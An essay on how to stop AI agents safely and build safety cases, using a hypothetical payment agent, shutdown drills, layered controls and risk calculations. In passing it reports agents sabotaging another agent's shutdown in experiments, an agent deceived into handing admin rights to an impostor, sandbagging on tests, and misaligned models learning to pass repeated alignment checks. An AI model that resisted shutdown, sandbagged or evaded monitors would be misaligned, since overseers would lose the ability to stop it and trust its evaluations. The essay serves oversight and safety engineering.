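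Chemical plants have a similar problem. An abrupt halt can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so operators shut plants down in a set order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces how the law came to reflect this. For example, even when an American court halts work at a site that poses an imminent danger, the law provides for the work to end in a safe and orderly manner.

Rules for AI are much vaguer. The European Union's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state", but it doesn't define that state or explain how to reach it. Perez, a law professor, examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and none specifies the order of steps in a shutdown.

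An agent might count as stopped when nothing can take a new action on its authority and staff have a complete list of what it started, with every item finished, cancelled or on hold.

### An agent that pays suppliers

Gulf News uses a hypothetical payment system to show that stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent. The following invented case adds two more loose ends. By 14:05, a company's agent has done three things:

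- It has told the bank to pay a supplier £40,000, and the bank will settle the payment at 14:20.
- It has queued a change to another supplier's bank details, which the company's records system will apply at 14:30.
- It has asked a second agent, run by an outside firm, to pay a batch of smaller invoices from the company's account.

A monitor then raises an alarm, and staff decide to stop the agent. The table shows what each measure would do.

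| Measure | £40,000 payment | Queued account change | Delegated invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the model process | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | No effect if the bank has accepted the instruction | Works only if the records system checks credentials again at 14:30 | Works only if the second agent uses the same credentials |
| Cut the agent's network access | No effect | No effect | No effect, because the second agent runs elsewhere |
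| Cancel or reverse transactions | Works before 14:20, uncertain afterwards | Works, before or after 14:30 | May recover money already paid, but doesn't stop the second agent |

A model can only request an action, as Perez points out, and an ordinary program then carries it out. Whatever the model writes, staff can stop that program by revoking its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give it access to an account) or cutting its connection.

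The first step should be to remove both agents' ability to act, by revoking every credential they can use and blocking their connections to the company's systems. If the second agent pays a £5,000 invoice every two minutes, a 20-minute delay costs £50,000, more than the original payment. Ending the first model's process instead would leave the second agent running, and a supervising program might restart the first agent with its credentials still valid.

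Meanwhile, someone else should call the bank, because the £40,000 payment is easy to cancel only until 14:20. The queued change to the bank details comes next. It may be the most dangerous item, even though it moves no money itself, because if the new details are wrong, staff who go back to paying suppliers by hand will send money to the wrong account.

Staff can then copy the logs and the list of delegated tasks before ending the processes. Perez warns that cutting the power can destroy the records needed to reconstruct what happened. If an agent can still act after losing its credentials, staff should end it at once, even though this may destroy evidence.

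Staff reverse completed transactions last, because an agent that is still running could overwrite the corrections, and because staff need the full list to know what to correct. They also need their own credentials and network connection. A company that shuts down its whole payment system at 14:05 may no longer be able to recall the £40,000.

Some actions cannot be reversed. Perez therefore suggests a compulsory delay before certain actions become final, such as holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the company held all its agent's payments for 30 minutes, a stop at 14:05 could catch every payment ordered since 13:35. Suppliers would be paid slightly later, which would matter little for most invoices. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

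### Advice from Britain's cyber security agency

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. According to Gulf News, it says emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut agents off from the infrastructure that runs their models, not just stop the agents' own processes. According to CIR Magazine's article *NCSC*, organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly and should keep logs that tie each action to a particular system or user.

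The advice on logs matters as much as the advice on shutdown, because without logs, staff in the payment case couldn't tell which of the afternoon's payments came from an agent. Breaking the link to the model is harder when several companies are involved. In the payment case, only the outside firm could break the link for the second agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow.

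A pause button may also fail to stop an agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, and none reliably blocked an agent's actions when a run was paused, cancelled or timed out. A common fault was that a request for human approval paused one branch of the work while a parallel branch carried on. In the payment case, the account change could go through while a manager was still considering the £40,000. The tests used no AI model, so the fault lies in ordinary software and engineers should be able to fix it.

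### How often has anyone stopped a harmful AI system?

Perez also studied reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. The May 2026 version had 1,480 incidents, of which he used 80 to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400. Perez then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

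He counted any interruption of the system's deployment as a stop, whether it came from a technical cut-off, the company's own decision, a cloud provider, a court or a government agency. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete was not supposed to count.

| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The system was stopped | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
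| A stop was possible, but the technology or legal authority was missing | 632 | 52% |

Perez's main finding is that about 80% of incidents involved no stop, a figure that combines the last two rows. Financial Express reports it as the share with "no usable stop", but that description fits only the 52%. Technical cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for 32 of the 241 stops. Companies, agencies, courts and cloud providers made the rest.

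The 80% figure is fairly robust as a description of the database. Perez reports that settling the disputed cases the other way would raise it to about 86%. The figure is much weaker evidence of how often AI systems in general lack a stop, because a shutdown that prevents harm seldom produces an incident report.

The definition was also hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after the 2018 death in Arizona as a stop. He doesn't count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child, although in both cases the harm had already happened.

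The two models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in about 80% of incidents. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two coders who each marked 80% of incidents "no stop" at random would agree about 65% of the time. The models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible, so the split between the last two rows is much less certain than the total.

Perez settled disagreements with rules he had written before resolving the full set, and decided some of the hardest cases himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. Two models from rival companies can evidently make the same mistake, as Ron and colleagues also found with AI-written programs.

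His finding about whether legal authority or technology was missing is weaker still. Of the 632 incidents in which no stop was available, he attributes 506 to a lack of legal authority and 126 to a lack of technology. But his rules classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, even though he acknowledged in them that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. A coder who gave more weight to that limitation would put many of these cases in the technical group.

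The pattern reverses for the 120 incidents involving systems that acted with little supervision, including self-driving cars, robots and software agents. No stop was available in 35 of them, and in 30 of those the technology was missing. Perez's figures also imply that people or machines stopped 38 of these systems, and that in the other 47 incidents a stop was available but nobody used it. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the classification of autonomy was among the least reliable in the study, but they suggest that building a stop doesn't ensure it will be used.

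### Proposed duties to build a stop

No American law on AI gives a public authority the power to halt a running system, according to Perez. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would change that. It would require developers above certain computing and revenue thresholds to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down.

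The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order proportionate measures after a defined incident, from slowing a system to shutting it down. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model and its operating records during a stop. The bill sets no time limit on an order, no conditions for restarting and no sequence for applying the measures.

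As of early October, the bill was still with a House subcommittee. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that in September senators announced a bill that also proposes an "emergency button".

California's plans are at an earlier stage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September asking for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most advanced models, with continuing independent checks that they work. Five days later, his office named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The order doesn't yet require developers to build anything. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required a full shutdown capability, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

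The independent checks are a good idea, because a developer's assurance that its switch works is weak evidence. But a duty on developers alone would not be enough. In the payment case, the company, its bank and the outside firm control the most urgent measures, and the model's developer may not know that any of the three actions has happened. Perez proposes a shutdown plan, written before deployment, that binds everyone who would have to cooperate to stop the system.

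### Can a kill switch make things worse?

A shutdown mechanism gives attackers another target. Triton, malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was designed to reprogram the safety controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. The plant's staff discovered it only because it caused an accidental shutdown. An impostor can also give the order to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

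Agents may also interfere with a shutdown. Financial Express reports that in an experiment by Knecht, Schaller and colleagues with 17 AI models, agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Telling agents not to interfere reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it. These artificial tests don't show how often agents would do this at work, but they are reason enough to keep agents from accessing the switch. Sabotage was also more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse, which is another argument for pausing an agent before deleting anything.

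A switch that works can also stop too much. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. If a hospital or a water company had depended on either model, the shutdown could have been more dangerous than the problem it was meant to address.

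These risks are a good argument against a single switch for a whole model, but they don't justify having no switch. A narrow stop that revokes one agent's credentials leaves other customers unaffected. A security specialist quoted by IT Brew recommends making this possible by giving each agent its own identity and permissions, separate from those of the person who launched it.

He also recommends credentials that expire. If they last 15 minutes, an agent that staff can't reach loses access within 15 minutes after renewal stops. Agents therefore stop by default, even if nobody answers an alarm. But if the renewal service breaks down, every agent that depends on it stops, so an essential service needs a fallback. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI shutdown, such as triaging patients or authorising payments.

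Layered controls help when one control fails or an attacker takes it over. The payment company could revoke the agent's credentials, have the bank refuse the agent's instructions and block its network traffic. These layers add little protection if one administrator account controls them all.

Only a test can show whether the layers work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access and stopped all activity. It says the agents must be working together during the drill, because testing one agent at a time can miss what a group can do.

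The payment company could run such a drill with test accounts. It would let the agent send a payment, queue a change and delegate a task, then trigger the stop and record when the last effect occurred. Staff should get that time from the bank, the records system and the outside firm, since the agent's dashboard may show no activity while the work continues elsewhere. They should also practise restoring the service, including getting approval from the person responsible for the restart.

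Drills matter as much for the people as for the equipment. Perez cites an aviation finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to clear its most serious alerts, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An autonomous shutdown would need an even clearer definition of the safe state, because nobody would be there to notice that the bank still had an instruction to pay. The system's owner should also repeat the drill whenever an agent gets a new tool, because each tool is another place where work can continue after a stop.

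## How much credit should these layers get in an AI safety case?

A successful drill shows a stop can work, but the owner still has to show how far it reduces the risk. Suppose the company whose agent pays suppliers has added two protective layers. A guard, an ordinary program, compares each payment with the purchase orders the company's buyers enter. If a payment has no matching order, the guard blocks it and revokes the agent's credentials. A clerk reviews the payments the guard lets through and has 30 minutes to recall any that look wrong.

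### A case fragment for a payment agent

The top claim in the safety case might be that the agent, with its current model and tools, makes a harmful payment in fewer than 1 task in 100,000. A harmful payment here means one over £10,000 that the company did not owe and cannot recover.

Nobody can check a claim that an AI system won't cause severe harm unless the safety case defines severe harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm in that safety case, so the reviewers had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

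Four smaller claims support the top one. The evidence in the table is invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The guard sees the hazard | It blocked 97% of 3,000 harmful payments that testers planted | The agent may make mistakes that the testers did not think of |
| The guard fails separately from the agent | It contains no AI, and the agent cannot edit purchase orders | A forged order could mislead the agent, the guard and the clerk |
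| The layers act in time | The guard blocks a payment within a second, and clerks finish each review within 30 minutes | The bank settles some payments before the clerk sees them |
| A trip leads to a safe state | In a drill, no payments went out after the trip, and staff paid urgent bills by hand | An outside firm's agent may still be able to pay |

Each claim also needs an argument that connects it to the evidence, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. For the guard, that means explaining why the planted payments resemble the ones the agent will get wrong. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published template for AI cyber risks because it goes straight from a claim to its evidence.

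OpenAI's evidence for one of its monitors comes from replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But OpenAI already knew about these cases, so the replay can't show whether the monitor would catch a previously unnoticed kind of misbehaviour. Developers can test for more kinds of misbehaviour by planting failures. Anthropic, for example, plans to check its alignment assessments, which look for signs that a model has the wrong aims, on models that it has deliberately made misaligned. Such tests are still limited to failures that the testers can imagine.

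The claim that the layers fail independently needs the most scrutiny, because it lets the owner multiply their failure rates. IEC 61511 limits the credit for an ordinary control system to about a tenfold reduction in risk. Programmers working separately often make the same mistakes, and corrupted data made the ordinary power-grid gate almost useless. The payment guard has a better source of information than that gate, but a forged purchase order would defeat it.

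OpenAI's timing has improved considerably since it announced its 30-minute rule in August. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a newer system, Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Before a model responds, the software that runs it requests permission from Control Room, which refuses if a person or a monitoring model has stopped that job. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which arises because the software stores permissions for a short time.

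An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in 35 seconds, compared with 360 in half an hour. But the 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to intervene, so a safety case also needs evidence on how long detection and that decision take.

If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, models cannot respond until it is working again. This is also a sensible default, much like a fail-closed valve that shuts when it loses power. The Insider reports that this already applied to OpenAI's frontier research and would soon cover the rest. The payment company would still have to cancel unfinished work separately.

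### What is the human check worth?

Suppose the agent attempts a harmful payment in 1 task out of 1,000. The guard misses 3% of these payments, and the clerk misses 10% of those that the guard lets through. If the layers fail independently, the owner can multiply these figures:

0.001 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.000003, or 3 harmful payments per million tasks

The agent easily meets the top claim's limit of 10 harmful payments per million tasks if the clerk can always respond before the bank settles. The guard lets through 30 per million. If 40% of them, or 12, settle before anyone can respond, the clerk can catch only some of the other 18. At a 10% miss rate, 1.8 of those get through, which brings the total to 13.8 per million, so the agent fails.

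The clerk will probably miss more than 10% of those 18, because the guard has already removed the obvious cases. The remaining cases tend to have convincing paperwork, which can mislead a clerk as well as a program. If the clerk misses half of them, another 9 get through and the total is 21 per million, seven times the original estimate.

| Assumption | Harmful payments per million tasks | Risk reduction from the clerk |
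|---|---|---|
| Guard alone, no clerk | 30 | None |
| Guard and clerk fail independently | 3 | 10 times |
| 40% of missed payments settle too early | 13.8 | 2.2 times |
| The clerk also misses half of the rest | 21 | 1.4 times |

The owner could hold every payment until the clerk has finished, which would reduce the total from 21 to 15. Alternatively, the clerk could check the warehouse's delivery records, which a forged order wouldn't affect. If that brought the clerk's miss rate back to 10%, the total would be 13.8. Neither change is enough alone, because the clerk needs both time to stop a payment before it settles and information beyond the forged order. Together, the changes would reduce the total to 3.

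Improving the guard helps in every case. Halving its miss rate from 3% to 1.5% would halve the total from 21 to 10.5 per million, which is still just over the limit. But the 3% figure could be too low. If the guard misses 10% of the agent's wrong payments in daily use, the total rises to 70 per million.

### How many failure-free trials does a claim need?

The owner could avoid some of these assumptions by testing the whole system on complete tasks. If each task fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tasks all succeed is:

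(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 30,000, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%. The chance is even lower if the system fails more often, so 30,000 tasks without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the claimed rate gives the approximate number of failure-free tasks needed for this level of confidence.

The payment agent's claim of 1 in 100,000 would need about 300,000 tasks. At 500 tasks a day, that would take 600 days.

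Even a very good system can fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than a claim of 1 in 10,000, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 tasks. The owner could plan in advance for a longer test that allows one failure, but it would take about 47,000 tasks. Extending the test only after a failure appears would weaken the result.

The tasks also have to be independent. A tester might write 300 scenarios and produce 100 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If all versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, the 30,000 tasks provide only as much evidence as 300, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

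Test tasks must also be representative. Suppose 1 task in 5,000 involves a forged order, and the system fails on half of those. Forged orders alone would then cause 1 failure in 10,000 tasks. Testers who left out forged orders could run a million tasks without seeing this problem.

The owner could check the guard and the clerk together more quickly by planting failures. The 3,000 harmful payments could go through both layers during ordinary work, with safeguards to keep any money from actually leaving. The guard would miss about 90. About 9 of those would also get past the clerk if the layers are independent and the clerk is always in time, but about 63 would with the early settlements and shared mistakes described above. The owner could easily tell these results apart without waiting 600 days.

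This test can't measure how often the agent attempts a harmful payment, but the guard's records from ordinary work can help. An agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks would make about 30 attempts over 30,000 tasks. This is enough for a rough estimate, though the owner would also have to look for attempts the guard missed.

### When the model or the attacker changes

A clean run is evidence about the version of the model tested, and commercial models change often. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build on models from outside suppliers, which may update them without notice. At 500 tasks a day, a model updated monthly would complete 15,000 tasks on each version, half the number needed to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

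The owner could argue that a model update made no relevant difference, but must then add any doubt about this to the doubt about the test itself. Tests of the guard also lose some of their value after an update, because the new model may make different mistakes and the guard, though unchanged, may catch fewer of them.

Attackers cause a more basic problem, because they don't choose inputs at random. Suppose 1 forged invoice in 10,000 would get through. A fraudster who tried 30,000 different designs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked, and could then keep using it. The system's failure rate against that fraudster would be close to 100%. Adapted attacks also defeated the original power-grid gate most of the time.

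A trip can limit how much an attacker learns. If the payment guard suspends the agent after the first blocked payment, a fraudster cannot practise on the live system 30,000 times. The company would face more interruptions, some of which a fraudster could cause deliberately, but this is a better defence than letting someone keep trying until a forgery works.

Developers can also weaken their own tests by reusing them. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes "many largely-independent lines of defense" to detect misalignment, including examining a model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring the model after release. If a test finds a warning sign, the developer looks for its cause, returns to an earlier point in training and tries again. Anthropic acknowledges that after many attempts, the model that finally passes may simply be good at evading the tests.

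A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that every retrained model is still misaligned, which is the worst case, and that each test misses 30% of such models.

- With two independent tests, 9% of misaligned models pass both. Within five attempts, there is a 38% chance that one gets through.
- With six independent tests, about 1 in 1,400 passes them all. Even after 100 attempts, the chance is only 7%.
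- If 10% of each test's misses have a cause that blinds all six, about 3% of misaligned models pass. Within 100 attempts, the chance is about 95%.

Anthropic suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all its proposed tests could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without seriously weakening them. By these figures, that would require better tests and almost no shared blind spots. Anthropic recognises the danger and recommends that researchers who know every test try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If they succeed, the tests need improvement, but Anthropic regards failure as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

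Anthropic also says the approach largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety, and expects its assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. The proposal is a sensible way to find more problems than any single test would. But six tests deserve much more credit than one only if the developer has evidence that each test misses different kinds of misaligned model.

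### Who tries to prove the case wrong?

The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so someone else should look for its faults. The review of Google DeepMind's case, on which six people spent about a day a week for three months, shows how much outsiders can find.

Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was as good as the best humans at hiding its actions and had situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running. The company then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

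Barrett and colleagues first questioned whether severe harm requires such skill at hiding. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the faulty software already had access to important systems, so nobody had to hide anything. If Knight Capital's orders went out at a steady pace, two-thirds of them were sent in the first 30 minutes, and a half-hour human check would have come too late for most of them.

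The reviewers also examined the evidence that the model lacked these abilities. They found moderate support for a narrow claim about the tasks Google DeepMind had tested, but only weak support for the broader claim about real use. One reason is that Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, could make it fail both sets of tests, which would be a common-cause failure in the evidence.

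Google DeepMind's case also relied on human oversight. It compared the model with employees, whose colleagues and managers can usually stop them from doing serious damage. Barrett and colleagues reply that AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, may produce more than people can realistically review, and can repeat the same mistake across many copies. Reviewers can also tire of alerts or trust the system too much. This objection is persuasive, and it also applies to the payment clerk.

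The review may be too strict. It applied the standards for a deployment decision, although the reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make one or had written it only as research. They praise the company for setting out its argument clearly and publishing it. They used a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to create, so their review is weak evidence that the method is better than others. Their counterexamples and their objections about missing definitions are convincing whichever method a reader prefers.

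Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI has proposed requiring a dissent report on each safety case. Someone from another team would write the report, with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case. Any one of them could veto the run, just as any one sensor can trigger a shutdown under one-out-of-several voting. But all the reviewers work for the same company and face the same pressure to release models, so several approvals should not count as several independent checks.

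Outside assessors can reduce this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026 for work that would complement its safety cases. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's control, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether any model has attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

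OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Limited access matters because assessors who see only what OpenAI selects may miss the same problems it does.

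### Do methods from plant and aircraft carry over?

Britain's nuclear industry adopted formal safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models also use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper cited the method's use in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles.

Lee and colleagues argue that traditional methods are not enough for AI. Engineers design a conventional system to a specification, so they can list its parts and work out how each might fail. But developers often discover what a general-purpose model can do only after training it, and its behaviour can change with the wording of a request. Many tasks also have no agreed right answer, so developers may have to show that a model is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues therefore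 want safety cases that developers update continually with new test results and monitoring data.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the method behind it. In established industries, work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. In most AI safety cases, developers instead argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because they found no dangerous behaviour in tests. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, not just because they pass the final tests. They add that the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI if none of the established techniques apply.

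The engine comparison is only partly convincing. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will affect an engine's strength, but an AI developer who removes information about weapons from the training data finds out whether this worked mainly by testing the model. A record of the earlier decisions would still help. If the payment agent's developer had trained it to finish tasks regardless of the consequences, a reviewer would want to know, even if the agent had passed every test.

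In September 2026, OpenAI accepted part of this argument. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a full safety case covering how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. If staff did not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically, which would close a gap in the August rule. According to Bu, OpenAI would also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new flaw undermined the case.

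Some of the proposals would make the evidence more reliable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' activity where nobody can change them. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training does not teach it to write reasoning that merely looks harmless.

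These guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a model's development into separate safety cases, because a decision at one stage can create a risk at another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on its alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This fits industrial practice better, but OpenAI does not say whether one continuous argument connects the stages.

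OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thinks that fully implementing it would be a huge improvement. That seems right, because naming a person responsible for the case, keeping secure records and pausing when the evidence no longer holds are all useful even if nobody can calculate the model's failure rate.

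The older methods also work better for a specific use of a model than for the model as a whole. The payment agent has a short list of tools, a clear definition of harm and a bank that records what happened, so its owner can write a fairly conventional safety case even though the model inside is hard to understand. The model's developer cannot do this for every possible use.

Both need a rule for when to reopen the case. OpenAI's leaders have suggested that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. The payment company would need a stricter rule, since giving the agent a new tool or connecting it to a faster payment service could invalidate its safety case even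 if the model didn't change.

### Do numbers inform or mislead?

Barrett and colleagues considered quantifying the strength of Google DeepMind's evidence but published only verbal ratings, such as "weak confirmation". They judged that the necessary probabilities would be highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped. In addition, the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing, which a more careful calculation would not resolve.

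The payment example shows why they were cautious. An owner who needs a result below 10 per million could lower the estimate of the guard's miss rate from 3% to 1.4%, and the total would drop from 21 to 9.8. If the 3% was a guess, nobody could prove that 1.4% was wrong.

Even a measured number can mislead if outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI has suggested basing capability thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It has published figures for its own models, but they come from the company's internal code, so others cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between developers and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

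But leaving numbers out can hide mistakes too. "Two layers of protection" sounds reassuring whether the second layer reduces the risk tenfold or by less than a third. The calculation also shows which assumptions matter most. Early settlement and shared mistakes make the result seven times worse regardless of how often the agent misbehaves or how good the guard is, so the owner can rely on that comparison even if the absolute figures are uncertain. Without the calculation, the owner might never have discovered that holding payments and consulting delivery records work much better together than separately.

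Numbers are therefore more reliable for comparing designs than for proving that a system meets a strict limit. The owner should state where each figure came from, give a range and show which assumption would change the decision. For the clerk, the estimated reduction in risk ranges from 1.4-fold to tenfold. The owner should claim no more than 1.4-fold until the guard and the clerk have been tested together on planted payments. At that figure the agent does not meet its top claim, so the company should hold the agent's payments and give the clerk a separate source of information before relying on the human check.
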